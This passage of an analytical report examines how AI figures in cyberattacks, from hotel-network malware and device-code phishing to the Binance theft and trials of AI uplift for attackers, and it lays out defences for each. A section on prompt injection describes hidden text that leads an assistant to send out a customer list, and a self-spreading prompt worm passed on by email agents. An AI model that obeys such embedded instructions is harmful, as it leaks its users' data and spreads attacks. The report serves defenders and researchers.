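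The defences are the same whoever wrote the malware. Travellers can use mobile data instead of the hotel's network and refuse any update that doesn't come through their device's own settings. Microsoft also suggests that employers issue travel routers that send all traffic through an encrypted connection to the company, and warns against reusing work passwords on guest registration pages.

### Genuine sign-in pages

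From 16 July some of the hotel pages sent guests to a real Microsoft sign-in page. Microsoft lets people sign in to devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions and printers, by entering a short code on their phone or computer. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code, so the victim unknowingly approves the attacker's access to the account. Checking the web address won't reveal the attack because the address is genuine, and a second login check won't stop it if the victim completes that too.

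Security researchers had described the trick by 2020, and Midnight Blizzard has used it since August 2024. Microsoft says the version on hotel networks "does not appear fundamentally novel", but thinks guests might find the request more believable when it seems to be part of getting online.

Criminals can rent the same technique. EvilTokens, a phishing service that went on sale in mid-February 2026, charges between $600 and $1,500 for a subscription that includes AI-written lures, according to the email security company Paubox. In April Microsoft described a large campaign it linked to the service. The attackers had used generative AI to tailor the emails to each victim's job, with subjects such as invoices, requests for proposals and manufacturing work.

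Microsoft calls the campaign's infrastructure "AI-driven", but it credits automation for the campaign succeeding more often than earlier ones. The codes expire after 15 minutes, so older campaigns failed whenever a victim read the email too late. EvilTokens' software removed most of that time pressure. If 100 recipients were willing to enter a code but only 20 would do so in time, removing the time pressure could give the attacker up to five times as many accounts from the same emails. That improvement requires ordinary programming, although a model may have helped with it.

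Paubox reports that device-code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, and attributes the increase to EvilTokens. That is 14.8 times as many attacks, or about 22 times as many per month if the figure compares totals, because the second period is two months shorter. The percentage gives little indication of how common the attacks have become, since a rise from 10 attacks to 148 is also 1,380%. Two waves accounted for more than half of the incidents, and EvilTokens did not exist for the first six weeks of 2026. The figure covers all device-code phishing, whether or not the attackers used AI.

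Reports also differ about the victims. Paubox says EvilTokens had compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks, while WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a campaign "targeting" more than 340. An attacker can target an organisation without getting into any of its accounts, so the second claim is much weaker.

Microsoft recommends that organisations block device-code sign-in wherever they don't need it. Unusually, this defence works however convincing the lure is, because an employee who enters the attacker's code gives the attacker no access. If an attacker has already got in, existing access can keep working for up to an hour after the account's sessions are cancelled, so Microsoft advises temporarily disabling the account.

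Rented services also give defenders a single target. Microsoft (2026) reported in its review of email threats from April to June that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, another phishing service, fell by 92% after Microsoft led an operation against it in March. Some of Tycoon2FA's customers may have moved to a competitor, which that figure would not show.

### Fake applications, advertising links and labelled decoys

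Recipe Lister, the fake recipe application in Unit 42's study, spread widely, and its only known connection to AI was its branding. Attackers have hidden malware in free software for decades, usually by imitating whatever people want to download at the time. AI has given them new popular names to imitate. It has also made people more willing to install programs from unfamiliar companies, since many real AI tools come from such companies. An employer can block both fake programs and unknown ones by allowing only approved software, but this annoys staff who want to try something new.

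Attackers have also used a genuine advertising link that sends visitors through a reputable advertising company to the attacker's page. A filter that checks only the link's first address may let it through. In the EvilTokens campaign, Microsoft saw attackers use respected websites and cloud services for the same purpose. These redirects don't require AI. A filter can counter them by following the link to its final destination when the user clicks, since the destination can change after the email arrives.

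In another campaign, attackers emailed disk images, which are files that open like a separate drive. The decoy documents inside carried a digitally signed label showing that ChatGPT had made them. AI companies add such labels so that people can recognise AI-made content. The label is better evidence of AI use than the tidy comments and emoji that analysts look for in code, because a signature is hard to fake.

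The label proves only that ChatGPT made the decoys. It could help investigators after an attack, but its absence would prove nothing, because most human-made documents have no label either. A decoy keeps the victim from noticing anything wrong, and an attacker without AI could have copied a real document from the internet. Criminals were also sending malware in disk images before ChatGPT existed. Few office workers need to receive disk images by email, so an employer can block them with little disruption.

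### Compromised AI components

Programmers build software largely from components that other people have written, so an attacker who tampers with one component can reach everyone who installs it. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that a group called TeamPCP had begun compromising AI software and the components it depends on to get into organisations. Google's forensic evidence shows attackers trying to move from the compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network and to carry out disruptive attacks, such as ransomware and extortion.

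This delivery channel is old, but it now also carries components that connect a company's programs to a language model. These components can be unusually valuable to attackers because they may hold the company's access keys for the model. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters who used one organisation's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. The thieves had found that organisation's AI keys at its software suppliers.

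Google also warns of "rogue actions", in which an AI system does something its owner did not intend. A tampered component can misuse whatever its host program can reach, so an attacker may be able to do far more through an AI agent with permission to read email and run commands than through an ordinary accounting program. Companies can reduce the risk by checking new versions of a component before installing them. They can also give each AI tool its own key with narrow permissions, so that they can cancel one key without shutting down everything else.

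### When the assistant is the one deceived

Text in an email or document can be written to mislead an AI assistant into following it as a command when the assistant should only read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Was AI Used in the Record 8.4 Trillion Won Withdrawal?*, Lee (2026), a South Korean lawyer, gives the example of an assistant summarising a document from a business partner. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list elsewhere, which the assistant takes for a legitimate order.

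It resembles social engineering, but an assistant may read all of its email, whereas an employee may ignore most of hers. The assistant also acts through accounts the company has given it, so a security system that only checks who is logged in will not detect a problem. Lee argues that the company must also check whether it has allowed the task.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated that such text could spread by itself. They wrote a prompt that acted as a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next. In their laboratory, email assistants that read the prompt passed it on in the messages they sent. The researchers named it Morris II after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The demonstration depended on assistants that could send email without a person's approval, so requiring approval would have stopped the worm from spreading.

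Criminals have since taken an interest in the simpler version. Anthropic lists prompt injection against AI systems among the methods opportunistic attackers use, along with searching for leaked passwords and attacking unpatched devices. This shows that the method is used outside research, but not how often it succeeds.

Lee recommends separating an assistant's permission to read from its permission to change, and its permission to draft from its permission to send, because he thinks telling it to ignore outside instructions is not enough. An assistant that summarises documents does not need access to every customer's data or the ability to send files to any address. These limits restrict the harm when someone eventually fools the assistant. They also make it less useful, because people buy assistants partly to avoid approving each email themselves.

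### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The case involved several of these channels at once, and people drew opposite conclusions about AI from it.

According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident said the hackers had advertised it above the real tool in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the exchange's wallets, the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer.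 After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft, and emptied five wallets in four minutes, taking 233 million units of the currency XRP. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The hackers did not need the keys, because they had reached a service that could authorise withdrawals.

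Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, rather than any AI the attacker had. The other steps relied on a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, none of which, he says, required an AI model.

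Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, seems to disagree. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him saying after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", and presents this as blaming AI for the breach. But the remark is about hacking in general, and could be true even if these hackers used no AI of their own. Lee thought they probably had used AI hacking tools, because they had broken into one of the world's leading exchanges. That is weak evidence, since skilled people have broken into well-defended companies for decades. Lee was also writing the day before Binance published its account of how the hackers got in.

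Segal's argument also has a gap, because a step that does not require a model may still have involved one. The hackers could have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or to disguise the person on the video call, and nothing published so far rules that out. The pace of the attack does not suggest AI, since the hackers took about five months and the AI-run credential theft that Google described in September took under six hours. However, attackers using AI could also choose to wait.

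News reports have made AI's role sound larger than the evidence supports. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first says that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but later says that the tool helped them reach the developers' systems and that they carried out the theft with stolen credentials. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) is more careful, noting that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

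In his headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames the theft on employees who let AI write their code. The claim probably comes from the first infection. In *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack Began with Installing an AI Coding Tool*, Chae (2026) says it happened while the engineer was setting up an AI coding tool. Segal describes the tampered program as a package manager, which developers use to install other software. Both descriptions may be right if the engineer needed the package manager to install the AI tool. In that case, setting up the AI tool gave him a reason to search for the program, but he would have found the same advertisement if he had searched for any other reason.

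It is also unclear what the internal AI tool did on 20 October. The Korea Times says that the hackers used it, but not that they deceived it. Someone who controls an employee's computer can use the employee's tools without any deception. If the AI tool had access that the engineer lacked, it opened a way in. Otherwise, an ordinary administration program might have served the hackers equally well. Binance could settle the question by publishing the tool's permissions and its records for that day.

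Using a victim's own AI also had some precedent. In 2025, Google had already seen live operations using QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer that searches infected computers with whatever AI tools it finds there. Segal's more cautious statement, that Binance is the first large incident in which the question has come up publicly, is easier to defend.

Segal's practical advice does not depend on AI. He doubts that anyone can reliably recognise a fake interview, because real coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run code. He recommends running such code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has little commercial reason to say detection is unreliable.

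Segal also points out that an employee infected during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He says he does not know whether this happened at Binance. Employers can promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

### New channels or cheaper ones

Attackers can use nearly all of these channels without AI, and used most of them before language models were widely available. The main exception is plain text that an AI assistant reads and obeys. A misleading sentence in a document used to cause harm only if a person acted on it. An assistant can now act on it without anyone reading it, but only if the victim has given the assistant the power to act. This channel therefore exists because companies have adopted AI, and would exist even if no attacker used a model.

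AI plausibly makes the old channels cheaper, but the savings are poorly measured. Nobody has published what the hotel campaign would have cost with human programmers alone. Device-code phishing is cheap with a $600 subscription to EvilTokens, but that price covers the automation as well as the AI-written emails, so it doesn't show how much the AI saves. Incident reports may also favour old channels, because investigators most easily recognise methods they have seen before.

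| Channel | AI's reported contribution | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel Wi-Fi login pages | Building and maintaining malware and servers | Mobile data, and updates only through the device's own settings |
| Genuine device sign-in pages | Emails tailored to the victim's job | Blocking this kind of sign-in where nobody needs it |
| Fake AI applications | A popular name to imitate | Allowing only approved software |
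| Genuine advertising links | None needed | Checking the final destination at the time of the click |
| Disk-image attachments | Decoy documents | Blocking disk images sent by email |
| Compromised AI components | Valuable access keys and permissions on the victim's side | Checking new versions and limiting each tool's access |
| Fake job interviews, as at Binance | None confirmed in the interviews; the victim's own AI tool helped later | Running outside code on a disposable virtual machine |
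| Text read by AI assistants | The assistant carries out the attacker's instruction | Limiting what the assistant can read, change and send |

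## Whether AI helps beginners or experts more

AI will enable more people to carry out attacks if it mainly helps beginners, and will make the most dangerous attackers more dangerous if it mainly helps experts. In the prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected, skilled attackers got far more out of the models than beginners did. This contrasts with the view that AI has lowered the skill needed for attacks without extending what the best attackers can do, which implies that beginners gain most.

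The largest trial from 2025 was too small to establish whether AI helps beginners or experts more. Since then, AI agents have become able to complete many test tasks with little human help, and the operator's skill matters much less on those tasks.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people, sort them into tiers by skill, and randomly assign half of each tier to work with AI and half to work without it. Everyone attempts the same task, such as breaking into a practice network, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as success. Because chance alone determines who gets AI, a large enough difference between the two halves of a tier is probably due to AI.

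Suppose 10 of 50 beginners succeed without AI and 20 of 50 succeed with it, while experts improve from 30 of 50 to 40 of 50. Both groups gained 20 percentage points, but the beginners doubled their success rate while the experts raised theirs by only a third. Which group gained more therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or relative to the group's success rate without AI.

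A trial can understate real uplift because volunteers may give up sooner than a criminal who expects a ransom. People in the control group may also secretly use AI at home, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that ordinary search engines now give them some AI help anyway. A trial can also overstate uplift, because practice systems usually have no one defending them and real criminals without AI can buy tools or hire help.

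These problems are common. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields including cybersecurity and biosecurity. The interviewees described models that changed during a study and participants whose skill with AI varied and kept changing. Half of the 16 studies they discussed had about 110 participants or fewer, which leaves few in each group once researchers divide them by skill and access to AI.

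*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison by Meta, found that the company's Llama 3 405B model gave neither beginners nor experts a statistically significant advantage over search engines, though beginners benefited slightly. Success varied so much between people that the study could have detected only large effects.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models, including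 OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main test was whether participants could complete three attack chains, each made up of all the steps of an attack. Across skill tiers, the differences between participants with and without AI were generally not statistically significant.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extra completions with AI, easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
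| Completions of the harder chains | Almost none, with or without AI | Almost none, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

An insignificant result means that chance could fairly easily have produced a difference of that size. It does not mean that AI made no difference. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a calculation with plausible numbers shows how wide they could be. Suppose half of the participants were novices, so that each group had about 39, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The standard error of the difference is

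√(0.20 × 0.80 / 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 39) ≈ 0.101,

or 10.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +38 points. AI might have done nothing for the novices, or it might have nearly tripled their completion rate. Even if the true uplift were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would get a significant result less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of one, RAND would have needed about 96 novices in each group.

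Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is even harder, because the comparison combines the errors in both estimates. With groups of 39, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of error of roughly 25 to 30 points either way. RAND rightly calls this "limited evidence" that novices gained more.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, so the trial could hardly measure uplift on them. It did show that the AI models of 2025 could not reliably help people complete a difficult attack. But a low success rate can still matter if many people try. Even if none of the roughly 78 participants with AI had finished, the true success rate could have been as high as 4%, which would be 400 people out of 10,000 would-be attackers.

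AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it taught them some basics, motivated them to continue, or both. If so, AI mainly stopped people from giving up, and companies should expect more persistent attackers, even if they are no more skilled.

The speed figures, also not significant, compare only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have made the AI group look slower, so the figures may understate how much time AI saved. Refusals by the models also slowed some participants.

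### The same challenges with agents

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up with a very different conclusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

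The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete such tasks.

The two results are compatible because the trial measured how much a chatbot improved people's performance, while the follow-up measured what an agent could do with almost no human help. A beginner using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, carry out the answer, notice when it fails and describe the failure accurately, whereas an agent does all of this itself.

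The follow-up also used newer models, so RAND's comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the switch to agents. Better models alone could make a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in late 2025, during RAND's trial, that models could complete apprentice-level security tasks half the time on average. In biology, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 trial in which models had not helped novices. It found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate.

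However, no beginners took part in RAND's follow-up, so its claim about them is an inference. The researchers already knew the challenges, and a beginner might not recognise a stuck process or know what to do about it. In one run, a model also used another model's earlier progress on the same target, which made the task easier than a fresh attempt. A trial that randomly gave beginners an agent, a chatbot or neither would test the claim directly.

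### What a person adds to the model

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people using AI with agents running the same models. The study followed 41 contestants in a 24-hour university "capture the flag" event, where teams earn points by solving security puzzles. The contestants could use three Claude models through a chat assistant. The researchers separately gave the same 17 challenges to four agent programs, testing each program with each of the three models.

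The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost under $100. Picking the best of 12 somewhat overstates the agents' performance, but two other combinations would also have placed in the top five. The agent program from the best combination scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model, so removing the person helps only if the model is good enough.

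A possible reason people did not do better, judging by the chat logs, is that many slowed the model down without adding any expertise. Contestants had said they would work with the assistant step by step, but most often they gave it the whole challenge. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these contestants were doing little more than passing commands and results between the model and the computer.

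The best contestants helped the assistant by telling it what they suspected and giving it details it could not access. One complete beginner instead asked it questions to learn the subject, and solved several challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

Experience with AI also partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Among contestants who knew little about security but had solved more than five security challenges with AI before, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with little experience of either security or AI, 85% solved one challenge or none. These groups were tiny (the percentages fit 7 of 11 people and 11 of 13), and the study can't measure uplift because everyone had access to AI. But it suggests that "beginner" is too broad a category, since someone who is new to hacking but uses agents every day may be very good at getting a model to hack.

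### Why the largest competition seems to favour experts

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. In its NeuroGrid competition, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges over three days. The figures in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* are more mixed than the account in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), which presented the results as showing that AI helps only experts.

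| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Higher-ranked AI teams had a larger advantage in speed over their human counterparts, but a smaller one in the number of challenges solved. Among the best teams, people could already solve most of what AI could, and the top human team solved all 36 challenges while the top AI team solved 32. The claim that AI helps stronger teams more is therefore true only of speed. Even the speed comparison across all teams depends on whether it uses medians or averages. Hack The Box used medians and found AI teams faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that they were marginally slower on average, a measure that a few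 very slow solutions can raise without changing the median.

The solve-rate figures also exaggerate the typical advantage, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, a ratio of 2, and on a harder challenge the rates are 5% and 0.5%, a ratio of 10. The average ratio is 6, but the AI teams solved only about 2.2 times as many challenges. Among teams that solved at least one challenge at NeuroGrid, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

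More seriously, teams chose whether to enter with AI. Those that set up agents may have been more skilled or committed than the rest, in which case they would have done better without AI too. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their results, whereas an uplift trial sorts people by skill before they start. If AI helped a weak team reach the top 5%, the comparison would count that team as elite. The top 5% of the 120 AI teams is also only six teams.

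Hack The Box warns that beginners' higher scores are a "productivity illusion", because beginners may not understand the answers AI gives them. The competition counted solved challenges and did not test understanding, and Hack The Box, as a training company, benefits if employers believe their staff still need training. Employers may still have good reason to worry about this lack of understanding, but criminals have less reason to, since an intruder can steal data without understanding how the AI agent got in.

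Hack The Box's later brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for businesses had registered agent accounts, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the success.

### Skill among real attackers

Anthropic's data on banned accounts cover people who were actually trying to do harm. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, which means that skill accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The growing number of users who wanted help inside victims' networks also included people of low and middling skill.

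This is good evidence that defenders should not dismiss an attacker for lacking skill. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because it does not show how the same attackers would have done without Claude. The way Anthropic finds accounts could also weaken the correlation between skill and harm. If investigators notice users who are either very skilled or blatantly harmful, the unskilled users in the data will tend to be the most harmful ones, and skill will seem to matter less than it does among attackers generally.

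### When the agent can do the whole task

Beginners have more to gain than experts on tasks that an agent can complete alone. Suppose a beginner succeeds at a task 5% of the time, an expert 60%, and an agent 80% regardless of who uses it. Handing the task to the agent raises the beginner's success rate by 75 percentage points and the expert's by 20. If the agent always fails without skilled help, the beginner gains nothing, but the expert may still save time by delegating parts of the work. Who gains more therefore depends on which tasks agents can complete alone, and that has changed quickly.

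AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's follow-up, completed 16 steps on average, so it was far from replacing an expert on a long attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Operators can also substitute money for skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no technical sophistication to do this.

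By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A beginner using the public version against a guarded company would face a harder task.

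Experts also keep an advantage on the most difficult work. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" tier. A beginner who could only hand the whole task to the model would have failed the Elite challenges.

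AI may help experts most by increasing the number of attacks they can run. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has limited states' most ambitious cyber operations and that AI agents will ease it. A standard uplift trial would miss this gain because it gives each participant one task at a time. An expert who could supervise ten agents attacking ten networks would get the same score as one who could supervise only one agent.

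## Whether existing defences still work

Unit 42 reports that ordinary security software caught every AI-enabled malware sample that reached its customers. Anthropic reports that one espionage group, GTG-20006, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and warns that attackers may now outpace the vendors who write detections. These reports can both be right because security software recognises malware in more than one way.

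### Recognising code and recognising actions

Signature detection, which looks for the code of known malware, is fast, causes few false alarms and can catch malware before it runs. But it fails once an attacker changes the code enough, and the vendor then has to find a sample of the new version.

Behavioural detection can stop malware that nobody has seen before, but only after it starts doing harm, and some legitimate programs behave in similar ways. Backup software, for example, opens thousands of files, just as ransomware does. Suppose a behavioural rule raises a false alarm on one device in a thousand each day. A company with 10,000 devices would get about 300 false alarms a month, and perhaps one real one. The vendor can make the rule less sensitive, but it will then miss less conspicuous malware. Spyware that copies a few documents a day is much harder to distinguish from normal use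 than ransomware is.

Anthropic's warning is mainly about signatures, which a rebuilt tool can evade while doing the same harm. However, Anthropic says only that "security products" had flagged the group's tools. Modern products usually combine signatures with behavioural detection, so some rebuilt tools may have evaded both. The group evidently still worried about signatures, because some of its malware blocked security updates on the victim's computer. Employers can also watch for this by checking which of their devices have stopped updating.

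All 12 of Unit 42's samples raised alerts, but they came from only five malware families. A product that misses 45% of AI-enabled families would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵), so the result can't rule out a product that misses two families in five.

A vendor also cannot use its telemetry to count malware that nobody has identified. Unit 42 records which files were on customers' devices separately from alerts, so its search could have found a known sample that the security software had missed, but it found none.

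Behavioural detection is only one of several checks that an attacker has to get past. Recipe Lister, a fake recipe application, carried a digital signature from a registered company, which at first kept the security software from flagging it. The software then found that hardly anyone else in the organisation ran programs from that company, and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. A test in Palo Alto Networks' cloud confirmed that the file was malicious.

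### Filtering email

UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system with about 23,000 employees, receives some 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) calculates that even a 99.9% success rate would let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month. That figure is probably too high, because it treats all 15 million blocked emails as malicious, and filters also block a lot of ordinary spam. The calculation is more useful for showing how much small changes matter, since a drop in the success rate to 99.8% would double the number getting through.

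Attackers are trying to get more phishing emails past spam filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 phishing kit that tests emails against spam filters and uses AI to rewrite the ones they block.

Rewriting a phishing email with AI works best against filters that analyse wording. Filters can also check whether the sender controls the address in the email, whether that sender has written to the organisation before, and where the links lead. Rewording the email does not affect these checks, but an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox passes the first two.

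### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

People can type a password and a six-digit code from a phone into any web page, so a victim who enters both on a fake one gives the attacker everything needed to log in.

Passkeys and physical security keys prevent fake login pages from stealing an employee's login. When an employee registers one with a website, the device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the private key, together with the address of the site the employee is visiting. The website checks the signature with the public key. A fake page has the wrong address, so the device has no matching key, and the employee has no code to type in by mistake. A more convincing AI-written email therefore doesn't make the login easier to steal.

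Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. Google had no comparison group, and it sells such keys. But attackers had strong reasons to target its employees, and zero losses is the expected result if the keys work as designed.

This kind of login does not stop malware already on a device from stealing the token that keeps the user logged in, or attackers from phoning the help desk to ask for an account reset. It also does not stop device-code phishing, which uses the genuine sign-in page and which Anthropic says was GTG-20006's main way in. Employers have to block device-code sign-in separately.

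### Confirming a request another way

In early 2024 a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. A video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues reassured him, and he paid out about $25 million.

The Arup employee had sought confirmation through a second channel, but the attackers had supplied that channel. Such a check only works if the recipient of the request chooses the channel, for example by calling a number from the company's own directory. An attacker then has to control the phone line or the colleague as well as the email account, and better writing or a cloned voice doesn't help with that. Each check takes a few minutes, so the practice suits payments, changes of bank details and account resets better than everyday requests. This reasoning and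 incidents like Arup's support the practice, but much more weakly than a trial would.

An AI assistant might remind people when to check whether they are being scammed. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested five models on 300 scripted conversations about renting a home, 240 of which were scams. As each conversation unfolded, the model chose whether to continue, ask for verification, warn the user or stop. The best model intervened in 96.3% of the scams and the worst in none.

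None of the models explicitly approved an unsafe request, but this is weak evidence of safety because one model met the standard without ever intervening. The models that did intervene sometimes gave the wrong reason. If a model warns about the size of a deposit when the real problem is that the supposed landlord has no right to let the flat, the user may negotiate a smaller deposit and still lose it. The scammers were also scripted, so they could not react to a warning as real scammers would. However, three of the five models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

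### Limits on what people can install

Two of the samples that Unit 42 found on customers' devices show why employers should approve particular programs instead of trusting anything with a digital signature. Recipe Lister was signed, and another sample, which posed as an installer for the file-sharing service Dropbox, had a signature in Dropbox's name. Employees who could install only programs on their company's approved list would not have installed either.

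A list of approved software works equally well against malware written by people and by models, because it doesn't depend on recognising the malware. But it can't stop an attacker who misuses software the company has approved. On a web server, for instance, an intruder may be able to upload a script that the approved web software then runs. CrowdStrike's finding that 82% of its detections involved no malware suggests that this limitation is serious.

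### Three servers in thirteen minutes

Attackers broke into an internet service provider that Microsoft has not named. In *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026) linked the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform made for authorised security testing. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers were searching customers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, they had planted scripts on three more servers so they could run commands there.

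One existing defence stopped the attackers from connecting directly from the compromised servers to the outside. Within minutes, they found another server in the network that could connect out and relayed their traffic through it. They also changed accounts, tools and routes after other failures, and ran several tasks in parallel.

Microsoft says the techniques were mostly familiar and that it cannot tell how the operator and the AI divided the work. A skilled team with prepared scripts might have been just as quick, so the case is weak evidence of uplift, though better evidence of how little time defenders can have. The case may not be unusual. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities.

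Defenders can isolate an infected machine by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security team. If the provider's software had raised an alarm at the first command, isolating the server after five minutes would have saved the customer records and the other three servers. After ten minutes it would have been too late for some of the records, and after 15 too late for everything. Few organisations have an analyst who can investigate an alert and act on it within five minutes at any hour, so the software has to isolate the machine before anyone investigates.

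Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes a ransomware attack that defenders stopped in under two minutes. A vendor will naturally choose a success for its own report, and one case can't show how often automatic isolation works.

The main objection to automatic isolation is the harm done by false alarms. An employee might lose an hour if the software wrongly isolates an office laptop, but wrongly isolating a hospital's patient records or an internet provider's main servers causes the kind of outage an attacker might have wanted. An organisation could isolate laptops automatically but, after an alarm on a vital server, block only new outgoing connections and new administrator accounts until someone has checked it.

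Speed also isn't much use if nobody investigates the alerts, as at the HSE.

### Whether training helps

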